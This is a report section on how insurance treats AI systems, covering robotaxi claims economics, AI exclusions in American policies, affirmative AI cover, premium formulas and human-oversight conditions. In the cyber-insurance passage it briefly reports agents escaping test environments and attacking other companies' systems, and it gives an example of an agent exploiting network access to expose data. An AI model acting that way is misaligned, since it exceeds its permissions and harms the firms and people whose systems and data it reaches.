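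If an average injury claim costs $25,000 and an average property claim costs $6,000, claims cost about 4.4 cents a mile at the human rates in the study and about 0.4 cents at Waymo's. Removing the driver therefore saves 4 cents a mile in claims. A driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 mph costs $1.33 a mile in wages. The company would want to remove the driver for the wages alone, and the lower premium adds about 3% to the saving.

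By the same figures, insurance prices would be a weak brake even if the machine drove worse than a person. Driverless claims would have to cost about 31 times the human level before the extra cost equalled the driver's wages. Taxi companies pay much more for insurance than private motorists, so the real threshold is lower. But even if insurance cost ten times as much, driverless claims would have to cost about four times the human level to justify keeping the driver. For robotaxis, a regulator's power to withdraw a permit seems a much stronger brake than the average premium.

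A carmaker pays no wage to a private owner who supervises her own car and, as in *Benavides*, can pass most of the compensatory damages to her or her insurer. It has little reason to make her supervision unnecessary unless customers will pay for the time they would gain. This may help explain why taxi companies have moved to driverless cars while most carmakers still sell systems that need supervision.

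### From miles to tasks

AI agents do not yet have a record like Waymo's. A mile is a fairly consistent unit, and insurers know how many claims human drivers cause per million miles. An agent's tasks range from reading a document to transferring money, and few companies have counted how often their employees made expensive mistakes in the same work. Without that baseline, an insurer cannot tell whether an agent is an improvement on the employees.

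Rare losses also take a long time to measure. If human reviewers let through one expensive error in 10,000 payments, an agent working alone would have to complete about 30,000 comparable payments without such an error before an insurer could be 95% confident that it was no worse. A busy company could reach that number in weeks, but the payments would have to resemble future ones, and somebody would have to notice any errors. If the developer replaced the underlying model halfway through, the earlier payments would count for less. Waymo changes its software too, but it tests each version for the same basic task.

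The biggest difference is probably that car crashes are easier to detect. A crash leaves damage and usually a victim who knows she was hit. A patient whose health insurer wrongly refuses an operation may never learn that software made the mistake. A premium based on claims could then encourage the health insurer to remove the nurse even if the refusals were getting worse.

The evidence from cars applies best to agents that do one narrow, frequent task with losses that appear quickly, such as paying invoices or issuing refunds. A company could compare such an agent's losses with those caused by its employees and give an insurer a study like the Swiss Re and Waymo one. Insurers have to set terms with much less evidence for agents that make rare, varied decisions or cause harm that victims do not notice.

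## What insurers have excluded since 2024

Insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't price. AI agents that do varied work have no claims record like Waymo's, and since 2024 American insurers have written AI exclusions for many kinds of business policy. These exclusions generally apply whenever AI contributed to a loss, even if a person reviewed its output. They may discourage a firm from using AI at all, but a firm that does use it can't regain cover by adding a reviewer.

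### Silent AI and silent cyber

A general liability policy is the standard business insurance against third-party claims for injury, property damage and some other harms. As long as the policy doesn't mention AI, the firm gets silent cover for AI losses at no extra charge, because the insurer did not consider AI when it set the premium.

Insurers also dislike silent cover because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains, it can lead to lawsuits over what the policy covers. An insurer's managers also can't see how much AI risk has built up across its cyber, professional and general liability policies. The staff who handle each type of policy see only a few AI losses, so nobody learns how to price them.

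Insurers had the same trouble with computer attacks. In 2017 malware called NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not exclude cyberattacks. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, because several governments blamed Russia for the malware, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them. Insurers call this kind of unstated coverage "silent cyber," and they responded to it by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern in AI, developing faster.

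When standard general liability policies began to exclude cyber losses, firms could already buy separate cyber insurance. By contrast, Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" policy (one sold under a state's licensing and filing rules) yet fills the gap left by AI exclusions, although specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover outside that system.

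### Verisk's forms and Berkley's exclusion

Most American general liability insurers build on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. The standard policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or invasion of privacy. In January 2026 three optional exclusions became available:

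- CG 40 47 removes losses arising out of generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from a separate type of policy, which covers harm from products and finished work.

All three define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses" (full text in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). This clearly covers an AI agent built on a language model but probably not a model that only produces a credit score, though an insurer could argue that a score is a response. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* objects that the definition lumps chatbots together with agents, which can do much more damage. Some insurers have filed their own definitions, which name autonomous agents, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions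 Filing Trends for 2026*.

ISO says it did not have this exposure in mind when it wrote its general liability policies, so the exclusions clarify what it always intended. But PropertyCasualty360 also notes that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, because nothing specifically excluded these losses before. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that advises policyholders, concludes that policies without an AI exclusion may well cover AI losses.

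The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. It wrote the exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors and officers insurance, which covers managers sued over their decisions; errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefit plans.

Berkley's exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Its definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, includes systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the exclusion applies to the credit score that ISO's definition might miss. Carrier Management reports that Berkley also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to identify AI content made by someone else. An accountant who uses no AI could therefore lose cover for a claim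 over failing to spot an invoice forged with AI.

To see how the four exclusions differ, suppose a building contractor uses an AI tool to calculate the spacing of the posts in a balcony railing. The site manager checks the drawing and signs it. Two years later the railing gives way, and a visitor falls, breaks her back and sues the contractor for $800,000.

| Exclusion | Policy it is written for | Effect on the visitor's claim |
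|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removes cover if the injury arose out of the AI calculation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | None, because she is not claiming for defamation or a similar injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed work policy | Removes cover under that policy, on the same test as CG 40 47 |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | None on general liability, but removes any cover for design mistakes under an errors and omissions policy |

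The health insurer whose nurse signs AI-drafted refusals would usually claim under its errors and omissions policy, so an exclusion like Berkley's matters more to it than Verisk's exclusions do. Employers that screen applicants with software like Workday's would claim under their employment practices insurance, where Lathrop GPM also finds absolute exclusions.

### Decisions that a person approved

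None of these wordings makes an exception for decisions that a person reviewed. The exclusion in the Verisk forms depends only on whether the loss arose out of generative AI, and many American courts read "arising out of" as requiring a fairly loose causal link. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for a single estimate or design decision, if that work contributed to a later claim. On this reading, the site manager's signature doesn't preserve cover, because the visitor would not have fallen if the AI tool had calculated the spacing correctly, and the manager merely failed to stop the mistake.

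The contractor could reasonably reply that the injury arose out of the manager's careless check, which is the kind of ordinary negligence that general liability insurance exists to cover. Jones Day points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover.

ISO's assault and battery exclusion, introduced at the same time, supports this argument. It removes claims arising out of assault or battery, and it separately removes claims for negligence in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the attacker. ISO's AI exclusions have no such list, so a court might infer that ISO would have named careless supervision of AI if it had wanted to exclude it. The insurer would answer that "arising out of" is already broad enough. The argument looks much weaker against absolute exclusions, which, according to Lathrop GPM, name inadequate AI controls and breaches of the duty to oversee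 AI.

If courts accepted the contractor's argument that a person was negligent, a human signature on the drawing would be of some help to the contractor in a dispute with its insurer. But a manager who barely glanced at the drawing would help the contractor's case at least as much as one who studied it. The signature would then preserve the contractor's insurance without making the railing any safer.

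Detailed logs of what the AI tool did and who approved it could also work against the firm, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies and could use the logs to do so. *Acting with AI* argues that courts should rely on such logs when they divide blame, but a firm whose policy excludes AI has a reason to keep fewer of them. The visitor may not know that the contractor used AI, so her complaint may not mention it. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that cover often depends on how the plaintiff describes the claim.

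Jones Day suggests that firms try to negotiate exceptions for incidental use of AI, for negligence and for vicarious liability. An exception for vicarious liability would come closest to protecting reviewed decisions, since it would preserve cover when an employee's carelessness caused the loss, even if the employee had not done a thorough review. Lathrop GPM advises companies to strengthen human oversight and approval. This may help when they apply for insurance, but neither Verisk's forms nor the published parts of Berkley's exclusion restore any cover to companies that do it.

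### Filed, approved and attached

An insurer usually files the wording of an AI exclusion with a state insurance regulator, the regulator accepts it, and an underwriter then attaches it to a particular customer's policy. Only the last step changes that customer's coverage, and it has the least public information.

Some of the earliest exclusions came from surplus lines insurers and left almost no public record. These insurers take on unusual risks and can generally use their own wording without a regulator's approval. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Independent Agent before Verisk's forms became available, reported that some surplus lines insurers were already excluding AI.

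State filings give a better record from July 2025, when ISO published its forms. Insurers began filing them a month later. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (25 November 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were seeking regulators' approval for AI exclusions. AIG told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time, so an insurer may file an exclusion as a precaution.

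Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb won regulators' approval to drop AI coverage, according to The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (April 2026). Travelers had also applied, and regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

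Trades Coverage has published the fullest count of generative AI exclusions. Its review of state filings, which Rosanes describes, found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. New filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. About 97% of the records concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

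The later article *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the figure of 2,369, but that figure counts filings, not policies. An insurance group that files one wording for five subsidiaries in 40 states could create 200 records before adding it to any policy. One record could also lead to an exclusion in thousands of policies.

Nobody seems to know how many policies have an AI exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, told Carrier Management in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In November Erin Kenneally, whose company serves insurers, told Hinton that an insurer that files an exclusion has not necessarily implemented it.

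Predictions of rapid adoption rest partly on how widely insurers use ISO's wording, which underlies about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. If every insurer using ISO wording attached an exclusion, the exclusions would reach at most that share of policies. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover and would benefit from wide adoption, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

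Alana McMullin, a partner at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. But Lam argues that exclusions keep insurance available, because an underwriter who can't exclude one risk may refuse to insure the customer at all.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure is probably rough because, according to the same passage, many insurers don't ask customers about this exposure and so don't know how large it is. The lead author also works for a company that underwrites AI risk. But a high figure is plausible for that date, because most business policies last a year. A policy that began in December 2025 would not normally gain a new exclusion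 until renewal in December 2026. The share has probably fallen since March.

Counting exclusions can also understate how much cover has been lost. Fenwick describes insurers narrowing definitions, rewriting their basic policy forms or asking new questions on applications, so that a policy with no visible AI exclusion covers less than it used to. The policyholder may find out only when it makes a claim.

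### Cyber insurers and AI agents

Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI. Claims Journal reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (August 2026) that they were generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, without adding exclusions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, with no reported damage. The insurer QBE said it treats AI as amplifying familiar cyber risks, and Beazley said its customers want AI included in broad cyber policies. However, PYMNTS cites a Financial Times report that insurers also want to cap what cyber policies pay for AI losses.

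Even without an exclusion, cyber policies may not cover harm caused by an autonomous agent, because they usually pay after a security event, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password. In Claims Journal's example, a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent has permission to be on the network.

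Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. If a firm lets an agent pay invoices without approval and the agent sends $2 million to the wrong supplier, the firm's cyber policy might not cover the loss. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for a fault in one model that affects many customers at once, which is the correlated loss they find hardest to finance.

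Losses without a break-in may be common. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber precautions, such as fixing known software flaws, would not have helped in 329 of them. Her review did not examine insurance, and publicly reported incidents aren't a random sample. But a made-up legal citation or a biased hiring decision involves no intruder, so a cyber policy is unlikely to cover it.

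The American exclusions may not be typical of other countries. Some British insurers whose main commercial policies did not mention AI are adding wording that expressly covers it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### Whether exclusions slow deployment

An exclusion can deter only firms that know about it, and Kenneally thinks many don't. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, likewise tells insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is a single page headed by an instruction to read it carefully, but a small firm may receive it among dozens of other pages at renewal.

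A contractor that stops using AI protects its cover for new jobs but not for work it has already done with AI. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake was made. If the contractor used AI to design a railing in 2025, under a policy that did not mention AI, and the railing gives way in 2027, under a policy with CG 40 47, the exclusion applies even if the contractor gave up AI in 2026.

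The contractor can keep its cover on new jobs by not using AI. If it does use AI, a strict reading of CG 40 47 removes cover whether the site manager checks every drawing or none, so firing the manager doesn't reduce its cover any further. The contractor would still pay for any extra accidents itself, but that gives it a reason to keep the manager only if it knows it is uninsured and has enough money to lose.

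Firms that want to keep using AI can move to an insurer that hasn't attached an exclusion, negotiate an exception or buy one of the new AI policies. A large company can set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns, to pay for losses that other insurers won't cover. PYMNTS reports that small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed because they often lack specialised cover.

It is still uncertain how much cover the exclusions remove, because courts have yet to settle what they mean. McMullin told Carrier Management in July 2026 that there was no bellwether case, and Lyons still described the coverage fights as "coming" in December. She expects the first disputes to involve directors and officers or errors and omissions policies. Insurers may find a very broad reading hard to defend. PYMNTS reports a concern that exclusions could make some policies "illusory", and courts sometimes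 refuse to enforce an exclusion that would leave a customer with almost nothing for its premium. The consultancy Bain found that 95% of American companies use generative AI, according to Independent Agent, so an exclusion for any loss with some connection to AI could remove much ordinary cover.

Limited evidence suggests that exclusions have not stopped firms from adopting AI. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan, in which 38% of more than 1,000 leaders in commercial contracting reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. AI use was therefore growing quickly in an industry whose insurers were filing thousands of exclusions, although many contractors may not have had an exclusion yet, or may not have known about it. The most common use, at 24%, was cost estimating, one of the tasks that Levin warned could leave a contractor without cover.

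## Insurance written for AI: prices, limits and conditions on human oversight

A firm whose ordinary policies exclude AI can buy affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. Unlike an exclusion, it can in principle reward human review, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes saves money when a person catches them and can pass on some of the saving as a lower premium. In the best-documented scheme, however, outside testers examine the AI system every quarter, while evidence about the people who review its work is optional.

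### What the policies pay for

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re describes the trigger as an unexpected error in a model's everyday performance, and says the cover suits frequent, small losses. Developers can use it to back a guarantee to their customers. Munich Re's *aiSelf* describes a related product that covers firms for AI they use in their own business.

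In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version for developers with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The Royal Gazette reports that it pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the developer and its customer agreed in advance, and that Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each model. If a developer guarantees that its software will read 98% of invoices correctly and it reads only 95%, the policy can pay without proof that the developer was careless.

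Armilla, a start-up that sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, also uses underperformance as the trigger for cover (Armilla AI, *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*). In January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026). Testudo, another start-up that sells through Lloyd's, has a limit of $9.25 million, according to AgentInsured, an anonymous website about this market.

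Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance with audits and certificates for AI agents. AIUC issued its first policy to the voice-software company ElevenLabs in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and traditional insurers back it.

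The highest coverage limits available in mid-2026 were about $50 million, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which estimates that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. It calls the policies expensive but gives no prices. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, and several of his co-authors work for AIUC, which sells this insurance and would benefit if the industry followed the report's advice.

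What triggers a payout affects how much an insurer cares about human review. Suppose a health insurer's software drafts wrong refusals 5% of the time instead of the agreed 2%, but a nurse catches all of them. A policy that paid on accuracy alone would pay even though no patient was harmed, so its seller would have no reason to charge less because of the nurse. A policy that covered patients' claims would pay nothing, so its seller would have a good reason to want her there.

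### A price without a claims history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and AI agents have almost none. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes this formula instead:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × loading for correlated loss) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

In an invented example, a company's agent pays 500,000 invoices a year (exposure), makes a mistake once in 100,000 payments (probability), and loses $20,000 each time (severity). The expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer makes no adjustment for system features because the agent's safeguards are average. It multiplies the expected loss by 1.5 because the agent works in finance, and by 1.25 because a fault in a shared model could hit many customers at once, which brings the figure to $187,500. If the insurer wants to keep a quarter of the premium as its margin, it charges $250,000.

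Insurers can estimate severity partly from incidents that don't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text, for example, creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Insurers can also gauge how large a loss could get through red teaming, in which testers try to make the system act as harmfully as possible, such as by sending money to a stranger. To estimate probability, testers run the agent on realistic tasks and count the failures. The best measure of exposure is how much the insured company uses the agent. The model's provider could report this usage, much as a device in a car reports mileage to a motor insurer.

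These tests describe the system the customer is running now, whereas claims data would describe an older one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Tests also separate good systems from bad ones built on the same model, a difference that an industry average would hide.

Tests are much less useful for rare failures. Checking an error rate as low as the invoice agent's would take hundreds of thousands of realistic payments. Insurers will also need claims data to find out how well test scores predict losses.

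The formula is a sketch, and it seems to handle correlated loss badly because it makes the charge proportional to the customer's average loss. Two firms that rely on the same model could lose the same amount in the year the model fails, but if one normally loses a tenth as much as the other, it would pay a tenth as much to cover that failure.

### What underwriters ask about human oversight

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that underwriters ask whether an agent only suggests actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and whether the staff in charge can explain its safeguards. It also recommends that they examine the procedures for oversight and for handing work to a person, "ideally including override rates and correction acceptance". Correction acceptance presumably means how often a reviewer's corrections stand. Measuring it would fix part of the problem with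 override rates, because a nurse who overturned many refusals but had most of her changes reversed would show up as a poor reviewer. These are only recommendations, however, and they include the two figures that would help distinguish substantive from token review only as an ideal.

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, shows what a company must do to get a certificate. The January 2026 version has 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Three of them give people a clear role in overseeing the system:

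- The company flags high-risk outputs for human review.
- People can intervene when an output is harmful or wrong.
- A named person is accountable for changes to the system, and the company records who approved them.

The third requirement covers changes to the software, so it does not require anyone to approve individual decisions.

myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* reproduces the requirement on flagging, which is optional and calls for evidence once a year. The core evidence is a written definition of high-risk outputs and proof that software detects them. Evidence about the human review is supplemental and can be a document that names the reviewers, a queue with target response times, or a record of their decisions. None of the listed evidence covers how often reviewers change an output or how often they are right. A target response time could even encourage token review, because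 approving everything is the fastest way to meet it.

AIUC-1 is far stricter about the AI system than about its human reviewers. Outside testers must check the system for hallucinations, harmful outputs and unauthorised actions at least every three months. A certified company could therefore know how often its agent fails these tests without knowing how often its reviewers catch a failure. AIUC revises the standard quarterly, so the requirements for reviewers may have become stricter during 2026.

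*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the rest of the system contains the damage. An insurer could test human reviewers in a similar way, by slipping known errors into their queues and counting how many they stop. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposes classifying AI incidents by source of failure, with human oversight as one category. If insurers classified claims this way, they could count the losses that a reviewer should have prevented.

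Other supporters of insurance conditions put little emphasis on human reviewers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require good risk management as a condition of cover. The practices it lists include data checks, documentation, adversarial testing and incident response plans, but not human review of decisions.

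### What a discount for oversight would buy

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges insurers to charge customers less if they have better safeguards, which could include human review. It gives examples of such discounts from cyber and nuclear insurance, but none from an AI insurer that charges less because people check the agent's work.

If the insurer took 20% off the invoice agent's $250,000 premium because the company employed a reviewer, the company would save $50,000 a year, or 10 cents a payment. At $30 an hour, that would pay for 12 seconds of a reviewer's time per payment, which is enough to click a button but rarely enough to check an invoice against an order. If software flagged the riskiest 2% of payments and the reviewer looked only at those, the same $50,000 would pay for ten minutes on each one.

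A discount could therefore pay for substantive review if the company concentrated that review on a few dangerous decisions. But if the insurer gave the discount to any company with a reviewer, a company could spend only a few seconds on each flagged payment and keep most of the discount. To avoid subsidising token review, the insurer would have to measure what the reviewer caught.

Insurers can also make oversight a condition of paying claims. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel International Control Services' cyber policy after a ransomware attack on the company. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers alleged that it protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly proposes letting AI insurers refuse claims from companies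 that no longer meet a standard.

A company that had promised to have a person approve every payment would then have a strong reason to keep that person, because it could lose the whole policy without a reviewer. However, someone who approves every payment without reading it would satisfy a condition worded that way.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Supporters of this kind of private regulation rely heavily on history. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because new electrical equipment was causing fires. UL wrote standards and tested products against them. Insurers and shops came to expect its mark even though the law did not require it, and building codes later required certification for some products.

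*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also credits UL standards with saving lives more recently, citing a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparks. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 that year to about 46,000 in 2019. This is weak evidence about insurers, because UL had stopped depending on their money long before, and wiring and appliances changed in other ways over the same period.

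Anaesthesia is a better example for human oversight because the risk came largely from what people did or failed to notice. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers gave the American Society of Anesthesiologists access to their files on closed claims, which the society used to work out which practices caused harm. Doctors who adopted the safer practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

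The society's monitoring standards, which date from 1986, require qualified staff to stay in the room throughout a general anaesthetic and to monitor the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation. Better instruments probably explain much of the improvement. But an insurer could similarly require both a reviewer and that she have the evidence she needs to spot an error.

Nuclear insurance comes closest to pricing how well people do their jobs. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that accredits operators' training and sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant's operations. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% depending on what engineers found. Shavell used the training of a power company's operators as an example of care that insurers struggle to observe. The nuclear industry found a way to observe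 it, but the industry has only a few dozen sites, and each can afford a long inspection. An insurer that collects $250,000 from the invoice company can't send experts to watch the company's reviewers for weeks.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, American professors of insurance law, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that people exaggerate how much insurers reduce risk. Insurers often don't know which precautions work, and an insurer that pays to find out has trouble stopping competitors from using the answer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts much of this, adding that insurers tend to hoard data and find it difficult to insist on safety measures when competing hard for customers. It proposes that reinsurers and regulators push insurers towards common minimum standards.

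Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, applied this scepticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They treat cyber insurance as a warning, because insurers have sold it for decades without doing much to make companies more secure. Instead, it has often helped companies manage the legal consequences of a breach. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers running the response to a breach often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the report became evidence in a lawsuit. AI insurance that worked this way would act much like a liability shield.

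*Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies with data on loss ratios (claims divided by premiums). Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. The report takes this as a sign that careful insurers had safer customers.

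This is suggestive but weak evidence. If you rank 20 insurers by loss ratio, the top five will look good even if they were merely lucky. The figures would be more persuasive if the same five insurers led every year. An insurer can also lower its ratio without making any company safer, by raising prices, narrowing its cover or rejecting badly protected companies.

The report cites a German survey which found that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. But businesses that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

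Cyber insurers seem to have helped spread multi-factor authentication, a specific measure that a company either has or lacks. Their record seems the best guide to what AI insurers will achieve, since both have many customers, fast-changing software and limited time for each application. AI insurers can probably get companies to install logs, spending limits and approval steps. Getting people to use an approval step properly is more like training nuclear operators, and AI insurers have not yet shown that they can cheaply inspect whether people do so.

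There is also a dispute about who should set the standard. AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the firms that certify against it and sells insurance priced on the result. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the security expert Lenny Zeltser compared this to credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they earn less commission if the agents they insure cause losses. That gives them some reason to be strict, though less than if they paid the claims themselves, and the commission gives them no incentive to prevent harm that never leads to a claim.

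### Cover as a way to deploy faster

Insurers mostly sell AI cover as a way to use more AI. Munich Re tells developers that aiSure can reduce the risk new clients see in buying AI, and promotes aiSelf as a way for firms to convince their own decision makers. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC's certificates help corporate risk managers decide whether to approve an agent. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written for the audit firm Schellman, begins by noting that agents now act with little human oversight.

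*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the economic case for insurance as a way to give businesses the confidence to adopt AI faster. It cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. AIUC estimates that better insurance could be worth about $200 billion to the American economy over ten years.

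AIUC based its $200 billion estimate on a forecast by the International Monetary Fund that AI will raise American output by up to 5.4%, which it scaled by the country's score for readiness to adopt AI. It assumed that the score would fall from 0.77 to 0.71 if institutions did badly and rise to 0.79 if they did well. The estimate is the difference in output between those two cases. The calculation does not measure whether insurance would change the score.

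The sales pitch is still believable, and it fits the economic models' prediction that good insurance can stop liability from slowing deployment. If the policy required substantive human review, a company would deploy sooner and still have someone checking the important decisions. But human review of flagged outputs was optional in AIUC-1, at least in early 2026, so a company could earn the certificate, reassure its board and deploy the agent without that review.

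### Losses too large for private insurers

These policies also leave the largest losses with someone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of corporate deployments, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that originate in the underlying model, including its hallucinations. To apply that exclusion, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the customer's request on the model alone to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, the customer would have no cover for an error it could not have fixed, although a good reviewer might have caught it.

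Private insurers could still pay for some disasters costing tens of billions of dollars. The report predicts they would offer almost no cover for losses above about $50 billion, including those from an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. A sudden loss of cover can also cause damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and some construction projects stopped because their loans required insurance that nobody would sell.

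One proposal is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading AI developers would cover one another's catastrophes, which would give them a reason to inspect one another, as nuclear operators do. This might be the most promising way to get serious scrutiny of human oversight, because the members would be few, expert and exposed to one another's mistakes. However, they would also be fierce competitors with secrets to protect. Another option is catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors charge a lot for that risk, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

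The report also suggests a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is expected to deal with anything more. In a $100 billion accident, insurers and the industry would pay about 13.5% of the cost. A backstop like this doesn't solve Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, but the government can partly correct it by requiring safety measures in exchange.

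A lack of insurance also held back nuclear power. American electricity companies refused to invest in reactors in the 1950s until Congress limited their possible losses with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. AI developers, by contrast, have released their most capable models without waiting for insurance against a catastrophe.

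## Surveys and past technologies: does liability change what firms deploy?

AI developers have not waited for insurance, but the businesses that use their models may be more cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it "no coincidence" that 60% of business leaders have deliberately slowed AI projects and more than 90% want insurance for AI risks. But the two figures come from different surveys, and neither distinguishes the fear of being sued over an AI's mistake from the fear of the mistake itself.

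### What executives say

The 60% comes from a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI. Apotheker (2026), BCG's chief marketing officer, published the figure in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* on the World Economic Forum's website, and the Forum notes that the views are hers alone. The figure covers only the 640 chief executives among the 2,360 executives BCG surveyed, most of whom worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

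According to Apotheker, these chief executives had slowed implementation over "potential errors and malfunctions". That phrase could cover the fear of being sued, but also worries unrelated to liability, such as an agent paying suppliers twice or customers leaving. "Slowed" is also vague, since it could mean two extra weeks of testing or a year's delay.

A firm can also slow one project while deploying more AI overall. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) shows that companies expected to double their spending on AI in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. Only 6% planned to pull back if the investment didn't pay off within a year.

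BCG also asked which three AI risks worried executives most. Data privacy and cybersecurity came first (53%), followed by a lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41%), regulation (39%) and technological failure (38%). Legal liability is not among the six answers BCG published. Some executives who feared lawsuits over leaked data probably chose data privacy and cybersecurity.

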